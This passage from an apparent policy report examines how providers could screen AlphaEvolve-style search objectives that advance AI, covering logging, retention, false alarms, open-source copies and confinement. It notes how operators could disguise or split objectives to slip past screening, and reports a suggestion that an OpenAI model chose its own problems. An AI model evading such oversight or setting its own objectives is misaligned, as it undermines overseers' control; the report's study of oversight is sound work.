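A rule based on what is being optimized would list kinds of code, such as training code, attention kernels and circuits for AI chips, and flag any submission that contains one. A reviewer can check the seed program against the list without trusting the operator. But matrix multiplication is both an old mathematical problem and the operation that takes up most of the computing in a large language model. A list that includes all matrix multiplication would flag AlphaEvolve's method for 4 × 4 matrices, where the goal was only to use fewer multiplications. Restricting the entry to matrix multiplication timed on an AI chip would flag the Gemini kernel but not the 4 × 4 method, which seems right.

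Google's job scheduling would not be on such a list, because its code is unrelated to any particular model, but improving it may have contributed more to AI than improving the kernel did. Suppose half of Google's computing goes to AI work and a tenth goes to training Gemini (both shares are invented). If Google spreads the recovered 0.7% evenly over everything it runs, AI work gains 0.35% of the company's computing. Cutting Gemini's training time by 1% saves only 0.1% of the company's computing. In this example, a rule based only on the code would miss the scheduling improvement, even though it contributed more than the kernel improvement that the rule would flag.

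Asking operators about their purpose takes little effort and can reveal things the code doesn't show. An engineer working on the Gemini kernel would say it was for training Gemini. But an engineer working on job scheduling could honestly say the aim was to waste less hardware. The rule fails here even though nobody lies, because the operator has no reason to think about how the spare computing capacity will be used.

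Judging an objective by who benefits has a similar flaw. Every team that runs jobs in Google's data centres benefits from better scheduling, including the teams that train Gemini. A rule that flagged any objective benefiting an AI developer would catch almost anything Google did for itself, even its work on the Spanner database. If the AI developer had to be the main beneficiary, the rule would catch the kernel but miss the scheduling.

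Scale of use comes closest to what matters. The reviewer would ask how much AI computing the result is likely to affect, which would flag both the kernel and the scheduling but pass a start-up's small experiment. The operator can't determine this from the code and has to forecast it. If the operator publishes the result, the scale depends on how other people use it.

### Encrypted computation on AI chips

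The hardest case is Google's work on computing with encrypted data. Processing encrypted data takes between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as much computing and memory as processing the same data unencrypted. Before the search described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, the researchers had rewritten one of the main calculations as a matrix-vector product, so that it could use the part of the TPU chip designed for matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve then searched for faster code on 100 TPUs and, within 24 hours, cut a central step of one encryption scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4. In a second scheme, two operations ran 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast as before.

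The evaluator resembled the one for the Gemini kernel. It rejected candidates that gave wrong answers and scored the rest by running time on real TPUs. For the first scheme, the correctness test encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the output and compared it with the expected answer. A reviewer who knew only that the score was speed on a TPU could not have distinguished the two projects.

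Some of the instructions to the language model would also have misled a reviewer. They described the model as an "expert hardware-aware compiler optimizer specializing in TPU architectures" and asked it to consider 8-bit numbers, which also speed up AI models. Other parts of the prompt described the cryptography, so a reviewer who read all of it would have understood the project.

Some of AlphaEvolve's optimisations are more likely than others to carry over to AI models. It unrolled a loop so that the program no longer had to load the same values repeatedly, and split a large array in two so that the chip could load data while it computed. Engineers also use both techniques on AI models. The largest saving, nearly half of the remaining time, came from removing a conversion between number formats. This is less likely to carry over, because it relied on the numbers in this encryption scheme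 lying between 0 and 255.

The project advances AI under a literal reading of the definition. The second scheme is widely used for machine learning on private data, so a faster version makes some AI models cheaper to run. But computing on encrypted data is too expensive for nearly all AI services at present, so a sensible reviewer would probably let the project through because its effect on AI would be small.

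| Basis of the rule | 4 × 4 matrix method | Gemini kernel | Job scheduling | Encrypted computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing optimized | Flag, unless the rule requires timing on a chip | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Stated purpose | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Main beneficiary | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Scale of AI computing affected | Hard to say in advance | Flag | Flag | Pass for now |

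All four rules flag the Gemini kernel, but only the one based on scale flags the scheduling. A workable procedure might therefore start with how much the operator spends on AI computing each year. A company that spends $100,000 a year can save at most that much on its own models, so reviewers could pass most of its submissions unless it planned to sell or publish the results. For a company that spends billions, reviewers would look at the code, ask about the purpose and treat improvements to shared infrastructure as partly AI work. They would therefore have to review Google's encryption project, which would probably pass.

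### Two proposals for a prohibition

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, would prohibit people from using AI systems to improve other AI systems. AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini kernel seems a clear violation, because a language model wrote code that makes language models cheaper to train. An engineer who wrote the same code by hand would not break this particular rule. AlphaEvolve's scheduling work is harder to classify, because it gave Google more computing power to run its AI models but did not change the models themselves.

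The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would restrict research, by people or machines, that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A much more efficient training method could fall under both descriptions, because it would let a developer do more with limited computing power. A new 4 × 4 matrix method would probably fall under neither.

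MIRI's definition fits the concern about AI development better, because a laboratory can't avoid the rule by having engineers do the same work. The test in *A Narrow Path* is easier to apply to AlphaEvolve, because a language model produces every candidate and only the target is in doubt. Under either proposal, a provider's staff would still have to judge how direct an improvement must be before it counts. MIRI's draft relies less on such judgements than a screening scheme would, because it also caps the computing power used for training and tracks AI chips.

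### What AlphaEvolve's provider receives

A provider's reviewers could apply any rule only to the information they had. Google Cloud requires a title of up to 256 characters, a problem description of up to 5,000 characters, the name of a programming language and some starting code. Users can also add context, which Google recommends keeping below 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for several hundred pages.

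During the search, the customer returns one or more named scores for each candidate, often with comments on what went wrong or how the program ran. Google stores the scores and the full source code of every candidate, so it has a fairly detailed submission log.

The form has no field for what the result will be used for. A customer may explain this in the description, but the description in Google's own sample request is just "Optimize the custom_heuristic function." The sample's title shows that the function relates to sorting, but a reviewer would need the code to learn more.

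The main omission is the evaluator, which customers run on their own machines. According to InfoQ, these machines can range from a laptop to a supercomputer. Only the scores and comments have to go back to Google. In the circle-packing tutorial, for example, Google receives a number labelled "sum_of_radii" and has to rely on the customer's account of how it was calculated.

The starting code may reveal part of the scoring. Google's tutorial describes an evaluation function and overlap checks as fixed code outside the block that the search can edit. But Google also advises customers to keep data-loading code and heavy validation libraries on their own side, because irrelevant code distracts the language models. As a result, the provider has less code to review and lacks the part of the objective that it would most need to see.

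Some submissions would still be obvious to anyone who works with language models. *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes a search over the settings for adapting a language model. Two of the settings are called "lora_r" and "lora_alpha", and in the example the search raised them from 16 to 64 and from 32 to 128. The feedback includes cases where the training run ran out of memory.

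### An invented log entry

Most engineers have no reason to hide their work, but they write descriptions for the search rather than for a reviewer. The following entry is invented, but every item in it fits the information AlphaEvolve collects.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Customer | A software company with an ordinary licence |
| Title | Block sizes, run 14 |
| Description | Improve choose_blocks so that it returns the fastest valid block sizes for each shape. |
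| Language | Python |
| Context | None |
| Starting code | A function that takes three matrix dimensions and returns three block sizes |
| Score of the starting code | neg_latency_us = −412.6 |
| Best score | neg_latency_us = −371.9 |
| Comment on a failed candidate | Out of on-chip memory at 8192 × 8192 × 28672 |

An auditor with the right background could infer a good deal from this. The function takes three dimensions and returns block sizes, so it almost certainly divides up a matrix multiplication. The score looks like a running time in microseconds, with a minus sign because AlphaEvolve always maximizes, and that time fell by about 10%. The comment about on-chip memory suggests that the customer timed the code on a GPU or a similar chip. The dimensions 8,192 and 28,672 are the widths of layers in the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the company is probably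 speeding up a language model of that design. "Run 14" implies at least 13 earlier attempts, which may have had different scores.

The auditor could not tell from the entry whether the company was training the model or only running it for users, whether it adopted the result, or whether the score was really a running time. Most importantly, the entry doesn't show how much computing the result would affect. If this multiplication takes up 5% of the company's AI computing, cutting its running time by 10% saves 0.5% of the bill. That is $500,000 a year for a company that spends $100 million a year on AI computing, and $100 for one that spends $20,000.

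The log gives the provider a good idea of the search effort *E* and the improvement *I* in the earlier formula, but only some evidence about the relevance *R* and almost none about the scale *S*. The provider could learn much of the missing information by asking the customer. If the customer also rented its chips from Google, the billing records would give a rough upper limit on the scale, at least for the work it did on those chips.

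### Existing checks and how long the records last

AlphaEvolve already screens submissions with its safety classifier and refuses requests when the classifier is unavailable. The language models also have their own filters, which can drop a candidate during a search. But Google Cloud states that AlphaEvolve does not support Model Armor, a separate Google product that screens language models' inputs and outputs.

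Google could also train its classifier to recognise AI-advancing objectives, which would probably be the cheapest form of review. But the classifier would still lack the evaluator and any information about scale, so it could do little more than flag cases for a person to check.

Google also monitors its AI services for abuse, under rules that depend on the model. The table gives these rules as Google Cloud describes them, and its last column compares them with the list of models that AlphaEvolve offers.

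| Models | What Google may log | Kept for | Main exemption | Does it cover AlphaEvolve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google models | Prompts, when classifiers find suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement | Probably, but Google does not name it |
| "Google Frontier Models", currently a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer cyber restrictions | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, in the customer's environment | Master Agreement customers are exempt from human review | Apparently not, since AlphaEvolve does not list this version |
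| "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects approved for zero retention | No, AlphaEvolve offers only Gemini models |

The rules for ordinary models apply to "Google's Generative AI Services". AlphaEvolve fits that description, but the rules do not list individual products, so we can only infer that they cover it. If they do apply, Google can keep suspicious prompts only to check whether a customer has broken its acceptable use policies. An authorised employee may read the prompts and ask the customer to explain, and Google can suspend a customer who ignores the problem or repeats it.

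These powers would help someone review objectives, but only if there were a rule to enforce. Google Cloud suggests making a model faster as a typical use of AlphaEvolve, so an employee who found such a project in the logs would have no violation to report. The exemption from logging is another weakness, because large organisations often negotiate a Master Agreement with Google instead of accepting its standard online terms. The operators with the most AI computing may therefore be the least likely to have their prompts logged.

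Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains how customers who want Google to keep nothing can turn off caches that otherwise hold data for up to 24 hours, and which optional features to avoid. It also lists retention periods for some agents, but not for AlphaEvolve. CodeMender, which finds and repairs software flaws, and the Deep Research agent both keep session records for up to seven days.

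AlphaEvolve could hardly work with zero retention during a search, because it chooses the next parents from earlier candidates. Google must therefore hold the programs at least until the experiment ends, which can take up to seven days. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine API* lets customers list their experiments and delete an experiment, along with its programs, once it has ended. Google has not published a time limit for keeping records that customers don't delete.

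Some customers also have their own archive. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes a set-up for supercomputing work in which a storage bucket keeps the candidates, revisions and test results after the customer has shut down the machines. These records could help an audit if the customer cooperated, but an auditor cannot rely on a log that the audited company is free to delete. A provider that wanted submission logs for oversight would have to set a minimum retention period and keep a copy that customers could not erase.

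Google also promises not to train models on customers' data without their permission. This promise probably covers AlphaEvolve. If so, the worry about models learning from search records mainly concerns Google's own searches.

### Objectives that change for months

A reviewer could classify an objective correctly on the first day and be wrong a month later, because the work can change. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a May 2026 study of AlphaEvolve's users, each of the 11 mathematicians began with a 45-minute session in which the researchers helped to formulate a first problem. A reviewer who attended only these sessions would have missed nearly all of the 2,300 or more experiments that the mathematicians ran over the next three months.

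The mathematicians often started with a short run, looked at what the system was doing, then stopped it and tried a modified version. Once the set-up seemed to work, they moved on to runs of several days. One participant did this for a problem about the connectivity of matrices while running similar series on other problems. The participants were learning about both their mathematical problem and how AlphaEvolve behaved as they worked, so they could not have written the final objective at the start. Google's experts, who had more experience, also needed months to settle on their final objectives.

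A single approval at the start is therefore a weak control. The study describes revisions made to reach mathematical goals, and there is no sign that any of them turned a harmless problem into one that advances AI. But a company engineer could begin by testing a matrix routine on random examples and later switch to the matrix shapes used in the company's language model. The title and description could stay the same, and the change would be in the evaluator, which Google does not receive.

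Reviewing every revision would take too long, but a reviewer could look only at what had changed since the last approval. A version history would give reviewers a record of how an objective had developed, and it would save mathematicians time. One participant complained that "telling my experiments apart is really difficult", and another asked for a tree of modifications and an easier way to restore old versions.

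Software could do some of the reading. The interface in the study included a critique agent, a language model that checked each set-up for known ways a candidate might cheat the score. It caught common problems before the search began, although others appeared later. A provider could use a similar agent to compare a new evaluator with the approved one and alert a person if, for example, the test data or hardware had changed. The researchers caution that they have limited evidence for how well their tools work, so a provider would be unwise to depend on such an agent alone.

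The study also had much better records than Google gets from its cloud customers. The researchers logged every configuration, starter program, evaluation function and resulting candidate, but they still interviewed the participants and read their discussions to understand how the participants arrived at their objectives. So even a complete log may leave a reviewer with questions that only the operator can answer.

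The retention period also limits what a reviewer can see. If the provider keeps records for 30 days, a reviewer who checks at the end of a three-month project will find records of only the last third. A 90-day limit would barely cover the whole project.

### False alarms and missed cases

Even a good screen would produce many false alarms if few of the submitted objectives advance AI. Suppose customers submit 1,000 objectives, of which 50 advance AI, and the screen classifies 90% of each group correctly. It flags 45 of the 50 and misses five. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so only 32% of the 140 flagged objectives advance AI.

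In general, if a share *b* of submissions advance AI and the screen is right with probability *a* on both kinds, the share of flags that are correct is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

The result depends heavily on *b*, as the next table shows for a screen that is right 90% of the time.

| AI-advancing objectives per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
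|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| 400 | 360 | 60 | 40 | 86% |

Nobody outside Google knows which row best fits AlphaEvolve. In Google's July announcement, at least six of the 16 customers were working on AI models, which is close to the proportion in the last row. Google probably chose those customers for their impressive results, so they may not be typical. If the proportion is that high, false alarms are a minor problem, but a provider would face many correct flags, a lot of them for small projects that hardly affect AI development.

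False alarms are tolerable if a flag only leads to a few questions. Reviewing the 140 flagged submissions for 15 minutes each would take 35 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. If this review is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the screen, about 50 submissions would remain flagged, of which roughly 40 advance AI. The proportion of correct flags would rise from 32% to about 80%, but the two checks together would miss about ten of the 50 submissions that advance AI. The 95 false alarms from the screen would be much more serious if a flag meant automatic refusal, because each would block a legitimate project.

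The two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes. If a classifier misses a scheduling problem's relevance to AI, a busy reviewer may miss it too.

Counting objectives also treats them as equally important. If one of the 50 would save an AI developer $10 million and the other 49 would save $10,000 each, the large one accounts for 95% of the total saving. Catching that one therefore matters far more than catching 48 of the 50 rather than 45. This is another reason to sort operators by their spending on AI computing before screening what they submit. For the operators that spend the most, a reviewer might reasonably accept many more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

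The 90% figure is optimistic, because even experts might disagree about the encryption project. The calculation also assumes that operators describe their work honestly. The screen would be less reliable if they disguised an objective or divided it into harmless-looking parts.

### Better logs and trade secrets

A provider could improve its screening considerably by collecting the evaluator, but customers have good reasons to refuse. InfoQ notes that keeping the evaluator on the customer's side matters for companies with code they cannot share. An evaluator may contain secrets more valuable than those in the starting code, such as a detailed factory simulator, real customer records or the structure of an unreleased AI model.

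The objection is strongest where review would be most useful. If another AI developer used AlphaEvolve to speed up its training, Google would learn from a full log how a competitor builds its models. Google would also decide whether that competitor could go ahead. Even if Google's reviewers were scrupulous, the competitor would have little reason to trust them.

Customers accept extensive logging in return for access to some powerful models. To use Anthropic's Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT Astra through Google Cloud, an organisation normally has to agree that Google will log every prompt and response for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it must also let Google share this data with Anthropic. Some of these prompts almost certainly contain confidential code. Customers therefore weigh the loss of secrecy against what they get, and a provider with a good enough system can ask for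 more information than Google now requires for AlphaEvolve.

A provider could start by asking the customer for a short declaration rather than the evaluator itself. The declaration could cover what the customer intends to do with the result, whether the evaluator trains or times an AI model, and roughly how much AI computing the result would affect. These answers would resolve most of the uncertainty in the invented log entry without revealing any code. They might be false, but a signed declaration gives the provider grounds to act if it later finds out.

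The provider could also ask large operators for a cryptographic hash of each evaluator. A hash is a short string computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file and does not reveal its contents. In an audit, the customer would show the evaluator to an independent inspector, who would recompute the hash and compare it with the registered one. A match would show that the customer had not changed the file since registering it, but would not prove that the customer had used it to score the candidates.

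An independent inspector would ease the conflict of interest, since Google would never see its competitor's code. But the inspector would need to understand AI engineering well enough to recognise a disguised scheduling problem or a harmless encryption project, and people with that knowledge mostly work for AI developers. Keeping logs for longer is also risky, because a log of many companies' best algorithms over several years would attract thieves.

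A small company's answers about an ordinary scheduling problem would reveal so little about AI development that even the short declaration may not be worth the effort. For the largest AI developers, the inspection seems to justify the burden on them, provided that they stay with the service. But they may instead run an open-source system such as CodeEvolve on their own machines, where no provider can keep a log.

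## Does keeping the system inside one institution help?

Confinement means allowing only one institution to run a system. AlphaEvolve was largely confined to Google at first, which kept it from other organisations but did not limit what Google did with it.

The value of excluding outsiders depends on how much AI computing they do. In a hypothetical example, the owner spends $10 billion a year on AI computing, a thousand customers spend $1 million each, and the system cuts everyone's bill by 1%. The owner saves $100 million and the customers together save $10 million, so keeping the system in-house would remove 9% of the total savings. If a rival developer with its own $10 billion bill were also a customer, keeping the system in-house would remove just over half, minus any savings the rival could get from another tool.

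Keeping the system inside one institution also puts the evaluator, the candidates and the results in one place, so an inspector with access could check what the search was actually maximizing. Google, by contrast, does not receive its cloud customers' evaluators.

Confining AlphaEvolve to Google would do little to prevent theft, because customers use it through Google's servers and never receive the Gemini models. It would, however, stop customers from collecting its output to train a rival. Confinement matters much more when customers can install a system on their own machines, since anyone with a copy can pass it on.

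### Open-source alternatives

AlphaEvolve's design spread without anyone stealing its code, because Google described the search loop in its white paper and programmers elsewhere soon wrote their own versions. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve in 2025, and Robert Lange, Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin introduced ShinkaEvolve the same year. Researchers at the Brazilian company Inter&Co and the Federal University of Minas Gerais built CodeEvolve. All three use language models that anyone can download or pay to use.

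*CodeEvolve* compares the new system with AlphaEvolve's published results on nine mathematical problems. It also reports a test in which the three open-source systems each had the same language model and budget, and three attempts per problem. The CodeEvolve column in the table gives the better of the system's results with two sets of language models.

| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve | Best in the matched test |
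|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | CodeEvolve |
| 32 circles in a square | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | CodeEvolve |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.36583 | 2.36583 | OpenEvolve |
| 11 hexagons in a larger one | Lower | 3.93009 | 3.93794 | CodeEvolve |
| 12 hexagons in a larger one | Lower | 3.94191 | 4.00001 | OpenEvolve |
| 16 evenly spread points in a plane | Lower | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | CodeEvolve |
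| 14 evenly spread points in space | Lower | 4.16585 | 4.16579 | CodeEvolve |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50316 | 1.51343 | ShinkaEvolve |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.96102 | 0.88110 | CodeEvolve |

CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's score on four problems and matched it on a fifth. Its largest winning margin was about 0.06%, on the 32-circle problem. Its losses were larger, including one of about 8% on the second autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how much a function overlaps with a shifted mirror image of itself.

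CodeEvolve also came first on six of the nine problems in the matched test. Its developers ran that test and knew their own system best. Results varied a good deal between attempts. ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.532 on the 32-circle problem, but its best attempt reached 2.695.

These searches are cheap. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that anyone can download, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score on the 26 circles after roughly 900 model calls, for about $6. A set of Gemini models needed only about 400 calls but cost around $35. The developers also tried six models or model families without having to adjust the search, so an owner could not prevent such copies by withholding one model.

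### What the benchmarks show about AI work

The close scores on circle packing may reflect the problem more than the systems. ThetaEvolve, another open-source system, also reached 2.63598 on the 26 circles, matching CodeEvolve to five decimal places. If that is close to the best possible packing, any competent search will eventually reach it, and the benchmark cannot distinguish a good system from an excellent one. AlphaEvolve was well ahead on the second autocorrelation inequality, which left more room for improvement.

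The comparison also uses scores that Google published in 2025. AlphaEvolve has since moved to newer Gemini models, so matching its old scores does not mean matching the current system. CodeEvolve's developers note that they could not run AlphaEvolve themselves, and that the two systems may have had different amounts of computing power.

None of the nine problems has an AI-advancing objective. Bin packing comes closest in the CodeEvolve tests because of its link to job scheduling. The tests compared CodeEvolve's bin-packing results with the published results of EoH, an older system that evolves one function at a time. On 1,000 items and bins of capacity 100, CodeEvolve's best rule had a gap of 4.18%, against 2.24% for EoH (lower is better). With bins of capacity 500, CodeEvolve had no gap, against 2.13% for EoH. The better substitute therefore depends on the operator's data.

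A good score doesn't show that a system has invented anything, either. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code added during searches with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two similar systems were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier. Relying on old code and numerical tuning is a weakness in a system meant to discover new mathematics, but it matters less for AI engineering. Choosing block sizes for a matrix multiplication, for example, is largely numerical tuning, so an open-source system could do it well without inventing anything.

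Better evidence comes from people who have applied such systems to AI engineering. Pelleriti and colleagues describe GPU kernels as an especially active research area, because running time gives the search a clear score. CodeEvolve's developers list related systems for cloud scheduling, hardware-specific optimization and finding scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with its size and training. Given this work and Nvidia's and Meta's own searches, a large AI company could probably pursue most of these objectives without AlphaEvolve. A small company with no suitable chips or engineers might lose more without it.

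### A confined model with public results

OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical results from a model that outsiders cannot use. Its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released with the results on 6 October 2026, calls the model an "internal frontier model". The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The model resembles a general-purpose system more than it does AlphaEvolve, since nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI says it is "working to responsibly release" the model, so the restriction may be temporary.

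The effects have already spread well beyond OpenAI. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, says that a result it published in May had inspired further work by others. The clearest example is matrix multiplication. The work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^ω, where ω depends on the algorithm. The ordinary method has ω = 3, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. OpenAI's model proved that algorithms exist with ω arbitrarily close to 9/4, for which doubling *n* multiplies the work by only about 4.8.

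OpenAI's proof did not construct such an algorithm, but an outside researcher soon did. On 30 October, Pass (2026) gave an explicit method in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and generalized one of OpenAI's constructions. He needed the published argument but not the model.

This has not made AI cheaper so far. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* describes the result as mainly theoretical, with no immediate speedup for AI tools. The exponent describes how the amount of computation grows as matrices become very large, and it ignores fixed overheads that can outweigh the saving at the sizes AI models use. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI later claimed, in November, to have proved that no algorithm can do better than 9/4, which would limit any later search for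 a better exponent if the proof holds. But a practical algorithm would spread in the same way as the theoretical one, and every AI developer could use it.

An owner can close this route by withholding the results as well as the model. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, published in November, reports that the committee had declared itself satisfied and released about a million lines of computer-checkable code, but that the written proof was still secret. The committee's task was to judge whether the proof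 was correct, but a similar committee could judge the consequences of publishing an algorithm.

But secrecy makes errors harder to find. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers after experts found a significant error. Only about 42% of the main results had proofs that a computer could check. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its own advisory group had recommended publishing such details. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims of solving problems with a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model.

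It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, confining a system to one institution does not guarantee that people there choose the system's objectives.

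Other systems may soon catch up with a confined one. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* describes a November study in which another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the May result in eight attempts. Reproducing the result is easier than discovering it, since the researchers already knew that the problem had a solution. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics with AI.

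### Rumours and departing staff

Merely hearing that somebody has solved a problem can prompt a rival to try it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that AI systems or their users had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million award. It set its internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the model's agents took about 88 hours to produce a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down.

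The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it became public. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the output for the whole effort would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. He suggests that news of an unpublished solution may now be enough to prompt spending on that scale. A rumour that a competitor had halved its training costs would probably be at least as strong an incentive.

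People who leave the institution can take search results and know-how with them. A departing engineer cannot memorise the billions of numbers in a language model, but the results of a search are sometimes short enough to remember. AlphaEvolve's rule for scheduling Google's data centres, for example, has only four terms. The know-how behind a good evaluator is harder to write down, but it also stays with the person who acquired it, and a new employer could avoid months of trial and error by hiring that person.

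Secrecy agreements forbid former employees from passing on such details, but an employer can rarely tell when a former engineer uses a remembered idea. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. Keeping the system inside one institution therefore protects the model best, long and complicated programs fairly well, and short formulas and general ideas hardly at all.

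### The power of a single operator

Even if confinement worked perfectly, there would be reason to worry about who controls the system. Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle that worked exactly as intended would still be a source of immense power. It could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The operator might have no legitimate claim to this power and might not use it for the common good.

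AlphaEvolve is far from an oracle of this kind, and a 1% saving on training will not let anyone dominate the world. The argument becomes more relevant if many gains accumulate or the search finds much better training methods. The only institution with access could then use each improvement to build a stronger system while everyone else waited, and confinement would increase that advantage.

One reply is that wider access multiplies the sources of risk. If each of *n* operators independently has a probability *p* of pursuing a catastrophic objective in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

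1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is 0.1% with one operator and 63% with a thousand. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the related point that if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, somebody probably would.

The case for keeping the system inside one institution is strongest for objectives that few people want to pursue, such as designing a weapon. It is weaker for objectives that advance AI, because nearly every AI developer has a commercial reason to pursue them. One large laboratory could also contribute more to AI development than a thousand small firms, so the amount of computing each operator has matters more here than the number of operators.

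The two sides also disagree about which outcome is worse. Wider access lets more developers improve their models, which probably speeds up AI development overall but narrows the leader's advantage. Confinement probably slows development but widens that advantage, so people have reason to prefer it if they fear rapid progress more than a monopoly. A possible compromise is to let one institution run the system but give outsiders a say in its objectives, which makes the choice of institution important.

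### A company, a national laboratory or an international body

An AI company has the most relevant expertise, but also the strongest motive to use the system on AI, because improvements would save it money on every model it trains. Rivalry can also influence its decisions. According to Willison's account of the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write the paper about its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because it competes with Anthropic. OpenAI also said that data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A company that was the system's only host might similarly learn from outsiders' problems while competing with those outsiders.

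A national laboratory has no advertising business or chatbot to improve. It answers to a government, and through it to a legislature, although secrecy may hide its military work from the public and most politicians. But its government may also want the country to lead in AI, and faster AI would help with the Genesis Mission's productivity goal, for example. A laboratory may also lack expertise, and if it relied on a company's language models, as Oak Ridge did, it would not be the sole host.

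An international body could include countries that have no leading AI company and therefore gain less from faster AI development. Their representatives would have the most reason to question an objective that advances AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. The moratorium addresses a weakness of confining a single system, which leaves all the others running. But the proposal would let narrow AI development continue freely outside the consortium. AlphaTensor would presumably count as narrow, and so might a discovery system that speeds up AI training. AlphaEvolve would be harder to classify because it uses general-purpose language models.

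CERN, the European physics laboratory, is an example of how an international body could set its research problems. A council of delegates from the member states approves its overall programme and budget, while committees of scientists assess proposals for experiments. Governments therefore control the general direction without diplomats having to judge the physics. An AI laboratory could similarly let its council decide which kinds of AI-advancing objectives to allow and have specialists apply that decision to each evaluator.

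| Host | Main motive | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Cheaper and better products | Strongest in AI engineering | Owners, regulators and any outside reviewers it accepts |
| National laboratory | Public science and national advantage | Strong in science, but may need a company's models | Government and legislature, with less scrutiny of secret work |
| International body | Shared benefits, if members agree on them | Would have to recruit or borrow it | Member states, which may disagree or act slowly |

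CERN's experiments can last for decades, so its committees have time to deliberate. Users of a discovery system revise their experiments far too often for a committee to deliberate over each change, so an international host would have to let its staff change most evaluators without asking its council. Those staff would probably come from the same AI companies whose influence the host was meant to reduce.

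## Who reviews the problems a laboratory sets for itself?

Google's engineers can run AlphaEvolve on Google's own code without approval from anyone outside the company. Google writes the terms of service for its customers, trains the safety classifier and decides whether to suspend an account, and it can waive any of these for its own staff. Even perfect screening of customers' submissions would not cover Google itself, which probably has the most AI computing and so the most to gain from making it cheaper.

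A limit on an owner's objectives has to come from the owner's own rules, the law, or outsiders the owner lets in. The leading AI companies publish their rules about AI research in safety frameworks, which describe the abilities the companies consider dangerous in a model and what they will do when a model acquires them.

### A faster kernel, from proposal to production

Suppose an engineer at Google proposes using AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel for training the next Gemini model. The most relevant published rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April. The table covers the steps from the proposal to the release of a model trained with the kernel.

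| Step | Closest rule in the framework | Must anyone review the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer proposes the kernel | None | No |
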